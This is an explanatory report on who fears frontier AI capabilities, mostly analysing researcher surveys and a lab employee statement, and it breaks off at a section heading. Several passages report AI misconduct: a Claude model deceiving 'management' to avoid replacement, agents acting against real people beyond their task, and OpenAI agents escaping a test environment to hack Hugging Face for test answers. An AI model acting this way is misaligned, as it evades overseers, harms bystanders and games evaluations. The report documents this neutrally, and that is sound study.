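# Who fears frontier AI capabilities: researchers, companies, governments and the public

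## What is a dangerous capability, and how can fear of one be measured?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A single such model can write software, answer questions in chemistry or law, and carry out long tasks on a computer. Researchers, the companies that build these models, governments and much of the public worry about what they can do, though not all about the same abilities. The wording of a survey question also strongly affects how frightened people appear to be.

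The definition names no fixed level of ability, so the set of frontier models changes every few months. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by a mainly Chinese group with contributors from several continents, also defines the frontier by capability, with no threshold for a model's size or training computing power. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for governing the field, instead defined frontier models as those that could have dangerous capabilities, because regulators would often have to act before anyone knew whether a new model had them. According to the paper, the models then in use did not yet appear to have such capabilities.

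Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matches the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, put the gap at four to seven months for two other recent open models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. By next summer, anyone may therefore be able to download a model with hacking skills that only a few companies' models have today.

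### Capability and harm

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm if people misused it or if the model acted against its makers' wishes. A model can have such a capability without causing the harm, and a recent test shows how large the gap between the two can be.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a cyber range, or simulated network, on which a model plays the attacker. In April 2026 the institute had reported the first model to complete its simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy is harder because it has stronger security controls and its builders did not deliberately include a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

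Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The paper also reports that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These conditions weaken the result, but not enough to put the ability in doubt. They matter far more for judging what a criminal with the public version could do to a real company.

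A dangerous capability leads to harm only if somebody wants to cause harm, obtains a suitable model, and gets past the target's defences. The model also has to offer the attacker something that easier methods do not. Adrian Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argued in September that this last condition often fails because opportunistic criminals do well enough with software flaws that are years old, and so have little reason to ask a model for new ones. Writing eleven weeks before the Zero Energy result, Sanabria still expected them to adopt AI quickly once it could carry out a whole attack.

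By then, people who follow open models were facing the same question because of a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures nicknamed "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took the disclosures as a sign that the cyber risks of AI had begun to materialise, but was cautious about how much they proved. Lambert considered a security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance weak evidence of new harm, since that industry has always had hacks, and thought reports of overstretched emergency responders looked like the system working.

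According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), companies and regulators watch capabilities because testers can measure them more easily than the risk itself, even though capability is only an "imperfect proxy for risk". Many of these capabilities are also dual-use. For example, an attacker and a software owner can both use the ability to find flaws in the software.

Tests can overstate or understate how dangerous a model is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts using evidence published before December 2025, warned that performance in tests does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. It also reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could lead testers to miss a dangerous capability.

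### The capabilities that recur

Five abilities recur in the policies, forecasts and surveys. Cyberattack, which has the most evidence behind it, covers finding flaws in software, writing code to exploit them and combining these steps into an intrusion. OpenAI defines its highest cyber threshold partly in terms of zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker. At the end of 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still reported that models could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks, but that is now out of date, at least on simulated networks.

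Help with biological or chemical weapons is harder to judge from outside. A model can supply details about pathogens and laboratory instructions at an expert's level, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a weapon. How far a novice would get is uncertain, because building a weapon also takes materials and equipment, and nobody has a good measure of how much of an obstacle these still are.

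Automation of AI research means AI systems doing the work of designing and training their successors. It injures nobody directly, but people fear it because it could speed up everything else on the list and leave less time to prepare. Some of the danger would also arise inside the laboratory, before there is a product to test or withhold. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) makes the broader point that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

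Deception and loss of control are related because a system that misleads its overseers is harder to correct. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers told a Claude model to defend its goal above all else, then let it read that the company would shut it down and replace it. When "management" asked where the new model had gone, the old one planned in its private reasoning to play dumb and replied that it believed it was the new model. Because the researchers had ordered it to protect its goal, the exchange is evidence that the model could deceive, but poor evidence that it was inclined to.

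An incident from this year comes closer to showing inclination. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which agents (models that act on their own over many steps) had internet access and took sustained action against real people, beyond their task. The institute knew of several such incidents across the sector. The incident was a small-scale failure of control, far less serious than a system that nobody can stop.

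Manipulation is the ability to change what people believe or do, against their interests. Experiments have found moderate effects. In one with 76,977 participants, conversation with a model moved opinions on policy issues by about 12 percentage points. In another, with 25,982 participants, text from models moved opinions by 9 points and text from humans by 8. Using more computing power in training seems to make models slightly more persuasive, and one study found a gain of about 1.8 points for every tenfold increase. Outside the laboratory, a persuader must also get people to see the message, which competes with rival messages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which collects these figures, found little systematic evidence of widespread manipulation in real life.

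### Harms that need no frontier ability

Much of what people dislike about AI requires none of these skills at an advanced level. The same report prints a personalised scam email that a 2024 model wrote from an AI-made profile of its target, plausibly inviting them to join a research project. A fraudster gains little from waiting for a better model. Misinformation similarly depends more on reaching an audience than on brilliant writing. Job loss depends heavily on how many employers adopt AI and what they use it for. By late 2025, early evidence showed no effect on total employment but some fall in demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing.

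The boundary is blurred, because a stronger model can take over more kinds of work and can run a fraud from beginning to end where a weaker one only drafts the email. Still, the distinction helps explain why sensible people rank their worries differently. The World Internet Conference treats crime, damage to the information people rely on and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns, because they already do tangible harm. It says the conditions that could trigger catastrophic and existential risks are still poorly understood. (An existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a comparably permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future.) Two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether fraud or extinction is the greater worry, because one may rank harms by how certain they are and the other by how large they would be.

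### Whose fear?

This report compares AI researchers in general, the staff of the leading labs, the companies as organisations, governments and the public. These groups overlap a good deal. A scientist at Anthropic is a researcher, an employee and a citizen, and could appear in three different surveys. Ananya Karanam, of University College London, describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in industry, academia and government across over 90 countries, so its "researchers" include some company and government staff. The AI Security Institute is part of a British ministry, and its technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

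Companies and governments have no feelings to survey, so their "fear" can only mean what they write in policies and orders, and what they spend or give up as a result. Individuals can also answer questions, but measuring fear from their answers raises problems.

### Four ways to measure fear

The most common method is a scale, in which a pollster names a risk and asks whether the respondent is not at all, somewhat, very or extremely concerned. The question is easy to repeat and the answers are easy to count, but expressing concern takes no effort, and a respondent can be very concerned about ten things at once. In Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026), more than 80% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about each of several risks, while only about half agreed that the rise of AI made them anxious. The true gap may be wider, since agree-or-disagree questions tend to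 produce too much agreement.

An open question lets respondents answer in their own words, typically by naming the thing that worries them most. The results can differ greatly from those of a closed question, which offers a list of answers. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll taken after the 2008 US presidential election, which asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them. Of those given a list that included the economy, 58% chose it. Of those asked the open question, 35% named the economy and 43% gave an answer that was not on the list. *Eliciting People's First-Order Concerns*, a paper on surveys about taxation, says that closed questions may prime people to choose certain answers and may leave out the ones that matter to them.

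The open question records only a respondent's top worry and misses the second, which may be nearly as strong. Earlier questions can also easily bias the answers, since respondents who have just worked through a list of AI risks are much more likely to mention one of them.

A third approach is to ask people for a probability, such as the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. This separates how likely people think an outcome is from how much it upsets them, and researchers can score the forecasts later if the outcome can be checked. The wording matters because "extinction or a permanent loss of human power" covers more outcomes than "extinction" alone, so it can't be less likely. Some forecasts are also conditional, which means they assume that something else happens first, such as rapid progress in AI. These aren't directly comparable with unconditional forecasts.

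The last measure is what someone gives up to avoid the danger. In September 2026 TheWrap reported that Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher at Anthropic, had resigned and had said that AI's own builders sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Giving up such a job is stronger evidence of fear than a survey answer, but only of Coxon's own fear, since the claim about other builders is secondhand. Organisations give things up too. After its agents acted against real people, the AI Security Institute paused its most dangerous cyber tests until it had tightened internet access and set up live monitoring.

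What people and companies give up is also the hardest measure of fear to interpret. A company may delay a model out of fear, or because it is short of computing power, or because the delay is good publicity. Many people have nothing to give up. A nurse who thinks AI may end the world, for example, has no AI job to resign from. People who resign from AI labs are missing from the next survey of lab staff, so the staff may appear less afraid than before.

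### One hundred imaginary people

Suppose 100 people each think there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction, but they all worry more about fraud, which they expect to encounter within the year. The figures below are invented, and every row describes the same 100 people.

| Measure | Extinction | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat concerned, on a scale | 70 people | 95 people |
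| Named first in an open question | 0 people | 100 people |
| Median probability | 5% | 60% |
| Have given up money or a job over it | 2 people | 30 people |

One newspaper could correctly report that 70% of these people fear extinction, and another could correctly report that nobody does. A third could report a 5% risk, which readers might mistake for the share of people who are afraid, when it is the chance of extinction that each of the 100 people gives. These answers are not irrational. A 5% chance of extinction is enormous given the lives at stake, but people answer an open question with what is on their mind, which may be last week's scam call.

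The median can mislead as well. If 51 of another 100 people put the chance of extinction at 1% and 49 put it at 50%, the median is 1%, which suggests little fear, and the mean is about 25%. Neither number shows that the group is split almost in half.

Errors are most likely when the groups being compared were surveyed with different methods. We could split the first 100 people at random, call one half "experts" and ask them the open question, then call the other half "the public" and give them the scale. About 70% of the public would appear to fear extinction and none of the experts would, though both groups hold the same opinions.

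## What do AI researchers in general fear?

Most of the evidence about what AI researchers as a whole fear comes from two surveys. In 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) asked thousands of them to name their greatest worry, and about 3% of the answers concerned existential risk. A year earlier AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, had asked a similar group for probabilities, and the median answer gave an outcome like human extinction a 5% chance. Headline writers presented the 5% as a warning from the whole field, and the UCL team offered its 3% as a corrective, but the two figures measure different things.

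### The UCL survey

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected 43,325 papers on AI from January 2020 to February 2024 from arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers. They found 165,226 authors and invited a random 99,516 of them to take a survey. It ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and they did not pay participants.

The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, based on the 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished it, or 5.3% of those invited, and the analysis covers 4,260. The people who answered may differ from those who didn't, which could bias the results. O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection, since people who like questions of this kind are more likely to answer them.

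About 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, 71% had a doctorate and 81% were men. They came from 92 countries, most often the United States (25%), Britain (11%) and China (8%), and all answered in English. The sample also includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. It mainly represents academic research, and most respondents probably did not help build a frontier model.

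### The one greatest worry

Researchers answered the central question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", in their own words. The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will follow human values and stay under human direction, got 4.0%, and security got 1.2%. More researchers named hype (5.1%) than existential risk (3.4%), and 1.0% were most worried that progress might slow down.

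The team uses "misuse" to mean incorrect or inappropriate use, whereas in AI policy the word usually means deliberate harm. The top two categories are hard to tell apart in any case. One answer in the misuse category reads "Its a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands", which sounds much like malicious use. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents who worried about misuse described a particular case. Karanam did most of the sorting and acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories.

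The fear that appears most common depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. Nearly 25% of answers fell under at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, which the team groups together as worries about how people use AI after it leaves the laboratory. Worries about very advanced AI can be grouped in the same way. Besides existential risk and alignment, the table has categories for advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%), and the five add up to 12.0%. The combined share is at most 12.0%, because one answer can count in two categories and some answers about alignment concern today's systems. Still, with these categories combined, the team could have reported that up to one in eight researchers worried most about advanced AI, rather than 3%.

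The dangerous capabilities that companies test for hardly show up in the answers. The published table has no category for biological weapons or the automation of AI research, so any answers about them must fall under broader categories such as malicious use or speed. Manipulation has its own category, with 1.9%. In the summer of 2024, then, researchers tended to think first of people using AI badly, and few thought first of a specific capability that a frontier model might soon have.

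### The same harms as the British public, and more benefits

O'Donovan and colleagues also borrowed questions from a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Most researchers (87%) thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public, while 9% of researchers and 28% of the public thought the risks were greater. Fewer than 1% of researchers said that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

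The two groups were much closer on harms. From a list of possible negative effects, both put disinformation, the use of personal data without consent and cybercrime in their top three. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact. The researchers' greater optimism therefore seems to come mostly from the benefits they expect. The comparison is rough because one sample was global and the other was national and taken a year earlier, but the team found no substantial differences between its British respondents and the rest.

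Cybercrime ranked high in this closed question but low in the open one, where security and fraud together account for about 2% of answers. Researchers evidently consider cybercrime a harm when they see it on a list, but it isn't the first one that comes to mind.

### Employers and beliefs about AGI

Working for a company made less difference to researchers' fears than one might expect. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, and to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their greatest worry. Almost none named the environment, compared with 2% of university researchers. But Karanam reports that about the same share named existential risk in industry as in academia. The survey counts any firm whose staff post papers as "industry", so this comparison is weak evidence about the few companies at the frontier.

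Academic and industry researchers seem to differ less over training data than early results suggested. Tech Brew (2025) reported from those results that 25% of industry researchers would let companies train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public, while academics sided with the public. In the full paper, 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers want companies to get explicit permission from creators, and the team found no significant difference between the sectors.

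Belief about where the technology is heading mattered more. Just over half of the respondents (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. AGI roughly means AI with human-level ability in all areas, but O'Donovan and colleagues left it undefined, so respondents may have had quite different systems in mind. Existential risk or alignment was the top worry for 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 1% of those who didn't. Hype was the top worry for 2% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 10% of those who didn't.

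As a group, people who thought AGI was inevitable were more worried about catastrophe and also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, although these may be different people within the group. Even among researchers who expected AGI, about 19 in 20 named something other than catastrophe as their greatest worry.

### The 2023 survey by AI Impacts

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading conferences and journals. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people in October 2023, paid those who took part, and got answers from about 15%. The survey is now dated, since it took place within a year of ChatGPT's launch, but it remains the main source for claims about how likely AI researchers think extinction is.

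The survey also covered nearer harms. AI Impacts gave about half the participants eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The most worrying was the easy spread of false information, which 86% thought deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Even the least worrying scenario got more than 30%. Four of the harms have a fairly close counterpart in the UCL table, and they show how much the form of a question can change a result:

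| Harm | Named as greatest worry (O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024) | Substantial or extreme concern (Grace and colleagues, 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| False information | 8.8% | 86% |
| Manipulation of opinion | 1.9% | 79% |
| Malicious use (2024); dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (2023) | 10.6% | 73% |
| Economic inequality | 3.8% | 71% |

Manipulation ranks second in the AI Impacts ratings and about halfway down the UCL table. A gap like this is to be expected, since AI Impacts used a rating scale and UCL asked an open question. Nothing suggests that researchers stopped caring about manipulation in the nine months between the surveys.

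AI Impacts asked about extinction in four ways. Nearly everyone answered a general question. AI Impacts told them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percentage points of probability among possible long-run effects, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%.

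Each participant also got one of three more direct questions, assigned at random. The first was about the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. The second was about the same outcome caused by a human inability to control AI, and the median was 10%. The third was the first question with a limit of 100 years, and the median was 5%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance.

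The second question got a higher estimate than the first, even though it describes a narrower event. It should have got a lower one, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent, but mentioning a cause seems to have made extinction feel more likely. These data therefore don't support a firm distinction between 5% and 10%. The finding that many researchers give a chance well above zero is more reliable, because it appears in all four versions.

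Of the same people, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The median participant gave roughly even odds to the argument that AI doing its own research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. So researchers took the automation of AI research seriously when asked about it, even though the UCL table has no separate category for it.

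The median for extremely bad outcomes was already 5% in AI Impacts' first survey in 2016, and it was 5% again in 2022. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median was 2%. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists, which they also cite, 36% thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as nuclear war.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but the results still appear to be unpublished. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, wrote in October 2025 that they were "coming soon", and that notice was unchanged in June 2026. The responses are already about two years old.

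### The quarrel over the wording

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of the 20,000 people invited to take the survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at everything will exist, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He wanted careful analysis of particular risks and doubted that many respondents were doing it.

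Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that such vague talk draws attention away from more urgent problems. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a threat to human survival. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for predictions presents them as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are.

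Dietterich's point about the assumption is correct for the general question, but it can't explain the 5%, because the three direct questions didn't make that assumption and their medians were 5% or higher. The criticism that the variety of opinion was hidden applies more to the headlines than to the survey, which reports a wide spread of answers and describes it as striking. Van Erven's complaint is harder to dismiss. A respondent who has no mechanism in mind has little to base a number on, and the odd result for loss of control suggests that many of the numbers were not firm estimates.

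Grace answered in Scientific American that the world should have at least one survey that finds out whether AI researchers think existential risk is a real concern. She gave a longer defence in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in 2025. She argues that people have often said nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and that if this were true, it would be a good reason for the public to relax. In her view, it is useful to learn that it is false, even if the numbers are poor forecasts. She also thinks policymakers cannot avoid guessing about the future, because any decision to regulate or not rests on a guess.

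Much of the defence of the survey's results concerns who took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because they saw the word "extinction". The best evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, by their own account, also gave a median of 5%. If an influx of worried activists had raised the overall result, this group's median should have been lower.

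Grace also criticises the UCL survey. She puts its response rate at 4%, based on the number of responses analysed, and notes that the team excluded about 20% of completed surveys and doesn't appear to have reported any attempt to measure whether non-respondents differed from respondents. AI Impacts has the stronger case on method, but having a better sample doesn't mean it asked the right question.

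Researchers' estimates of extinction risk may depend on how the question is asked. In an earlier study, some people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". They gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower than others did. Perhaps people who write "5%" often mean "unlikely". AI Impacts replies that the effect has appeared only once, and that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. This is reasonable, but nobody seems to have tried the same format on a large sample of AI researchers, which would be a cheap way to find out.

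Grace concedes that the phrase about extinction and disempowerment makes the result ambiguous. Some respondents wrote in catastrophes other than extinction, and she thinks everybody dying may account for only a small share of the 5%. The survey therefore does not show that researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction.

### Why 3% and 5% are compatible

The UCL figure (3.4%) is a share of answers, and the AI Impacts figure (5%) is a median probability. A researcher could give human disempowerment a 5% chance, matching the AI Impacts median, and still name false information as her greatest worry. Her answer would then not count towards UCL's 3.4%.

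Many AI researchers must take both extremely bad outcomes and false information seriously. In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 86% of those in a random half of the sample thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Even if the two groups overlapped as little as possible, about 44% of researchers would belong to both.

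So the UCL result doesn't show that researchers think extinction is impossible or negligible, because the team never asked for a probability. Karanam's answer to the question in her article's title, "Our survey suggests not", goes further than the data, although she adds that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". The AI Impacts result doesn't show that researchers worry about extinction.

### Concern without much reading

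*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined how well researchers know the arguments behind these fears. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability a person gives to a catastrophe caused by AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part.

About 78% of respondents in one survey agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Someone can think a danger deserves specialists' attention and also think that people exaggerate it, and the 78% figure measures a fairly mild form of concern.

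Field then asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as keeping themselves running. This idea is a basic part of the case for fearing loss of control. In the detailed results, 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Field's abstract, however, gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. Everyone surveyed knew at least a little about machine-learning algorithms.

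Respondents who knew the safety concepts were less likely to call the risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. However, the correlation is weak (−0.23 for instrumental convergence), and worried people may simply read more about the risks. Nearly a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, who are both familiar with the concepts and concerned about the risks, so they may account for part of the link. In Field's own experiment, participants read either a short warning about advanced AI or an ordinary news article, and their opinions hardly changed, which also counts against the idea. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of the effect of longer exposure to the arguments, but unfamiliarity alone doesn't seem to explain the scepticism.

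### People who already fear the worst

People who work on these risks full-time give much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a poll before a summit on the subject. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, not just AI, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with the 5% from 2023.

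The bigger problem is who ends up in such a poll. Few people who think the risk is tiny make a career of reducing it, and even fewer are invited to the summit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows that an audience can select itself just as strongly. Before a public event at Harvard University, attendees gave an average answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question that AI Impacts had asked researchers, whose mean answer was 16.2%. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, but much of the gap probably reflects who attended.

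AI researchers are also self-selected, but perhaps in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. People who thought AI was likely to end in disaster may well have chosen another field.

Of the 59 safety leaders, 43 wanted more effort to go into preventing people from using AI to take over, for instance by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. On average they leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of AI itself taking over, though those who expected AGI soonest wanted to spend more. They were judging where extra money would do the most good, not which danger is greatest. Still, bad actors, who top the UCL list, also worry the people most afraid of extinction.

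### What surveys from before 2026 cannot show

The UCL respondents answered in the summer of 2024, when AI-assisted hacking was largely a worry about the future. The evidence has changed since then. In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, the computer scientist Dawn Song wrote that AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, an incident described in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

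The old surveys can't establish that researchers are now more afraid of everything. Concern about security may have risen from 1.2%, while concern about hype, which came from people who thought AI was being oversold, may have fallen. The vague answers about misuse don't settle the question, because a respondent who wrote "bad actors" in 2024 might have meant people making deepfakes, and might now mean people attacking a hospital's network.

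*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 international AI experts who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive pressure, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. They thought that, if nothing much changes, 18 of the 24 risks each have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. A financial loss of more than $100 billion counts as a catastrophe here, so a bad enough cyberattack would qualify even if it killed nobody. This definition may partly explain why the results sound far more alarming than anything from 2023.

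Attitudes to speed may also have shifted. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. A slower pace was chosen by 35% (30% "somewhat slower" and 5% "much slower"), and a faster one by 39%. In November 2026 *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differed, and the groups of researchers may have too, so the rise from 35% to more than half is only a rough guide to how far opinion has moved. Measuring the change properly would require putting the 2023 or 2024 questions, in the same wording, to the same kind of sample.

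## What do the people building frontier models fear?

The best-documented fear among people who build frontier models is that AI will take over AI research and then improve faster than anyone can understand or control. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement about that danger. A resignation in September and a news report in November suggested that some staff were far more frightened than the statement's careful wording implies. None of this evidence comes from a random sample, so it shows what lab staff fear much better than it shows how many of them fear it.

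### What the signers ask for

*Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Its signers see "a real risk" that capabilities will then grow beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. A model that helps build its successor makes the successor arrive sooner, and the successor can then do more of the work of building the next one. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, commented that safety teams already "have to sprint" every few months to prevent new risks, and that some problems will need more time than that.

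The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, so that the world can slow it down if necessary. They don't define these tools or ask any company to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the labs want a neutral party to verify that any slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules. Without one, a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less cautious rivals.

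The statement came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to Nolan, the OpenAI models were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Staff who had worried about a future loss of control now had a small example from their own industry.

### Who signed

The signers include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). For many employees, signing meant agreeing with their company's leaders, so it probably carried little risk, and they could also sign anonymously.

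A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from 28 July has 1,134 signers, 267 of whom withheld their names. It includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so roughly 10% of its staff had signed. OpenAI's share is less certain because the company was growing quickly. Fortune (2026) reported in March that it had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach about 8,000, which puts the share between 4% and 7%.

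Another 252 people signed after that copy was made. Even if all of them worked at Anthropic, the share of its employees who signed would rise only to about 15%. Percentages for Google and Meta would mean little, since most of their employees don't work on frontier models.

Most staff at Anthropic and OpenAI did not sign, but they may still be worried. Some may not have seen the statement in time, and others may have found it too weak or disliked the idea of government involvement. The headcounts also include recruiters and salespeople, a few of whom signed. If researchers were more likely to sign than other staff, the share of researchers who signed is higher than the share of all staff.

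People outside safety teams share the fear. Nicholas Joseph, who signed, leads Anthropic's pretraining, the stage that produces the base models behind Claude.

### One statement, several fears

Many signers added personal comments, some of which went well beyond the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared a coming "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds ever better AI, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every path without a negotiated slowdown soon. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to build systems smarter than humans before anyone knows how to control them.

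Other signers were calmer. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down because automated research could make it dangerous within a couple of years. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely. Danny Sawyer of Google expected pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because preparing a plan in advance would be better than improvising one in a crisis.

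Several people feared both the technology and the measures proposed to control it. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI opposed regulatory capture (companies bending the rules in their own favour) and was wary of what governments might do with such powerful technology, and so gave "a bit of a conflicted endorsement". Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, warned that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI into a few hands. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI worried that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced capabilities into private systems, where outsiders could not examine them.

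The comments about daily work may be the most useful. Joseph wrote that models do more of the work at Anthropic every month, including designing and analysing experiments, and that this had significantly sped up the company's progress. Alex Cloud, also of Anthropic, was still writing code a year earlier, with some help from Claude, but now gives it general instructions and lets it run the experiments. These are first-hand reports that research is becoming more automated. They don't show whether the trend will continue until people are hardly involved, and Joseph admitted not knowing where it would stop.

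The signers also mention cyberattacks, though they disagree about them. An anonymous Meta employee thought people had exaggerated frontier models' advanced security skills, but feared that even moderately capable models could attack poorly defended hospitals. Only a few commenters mention biological or chemical weapons, even though several developers had added safeguards against them the year before. This may not reflect how seriously staff take such weapons, because the commenters were responding to a statement about automated research.

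### Jacob Coxon's resignation

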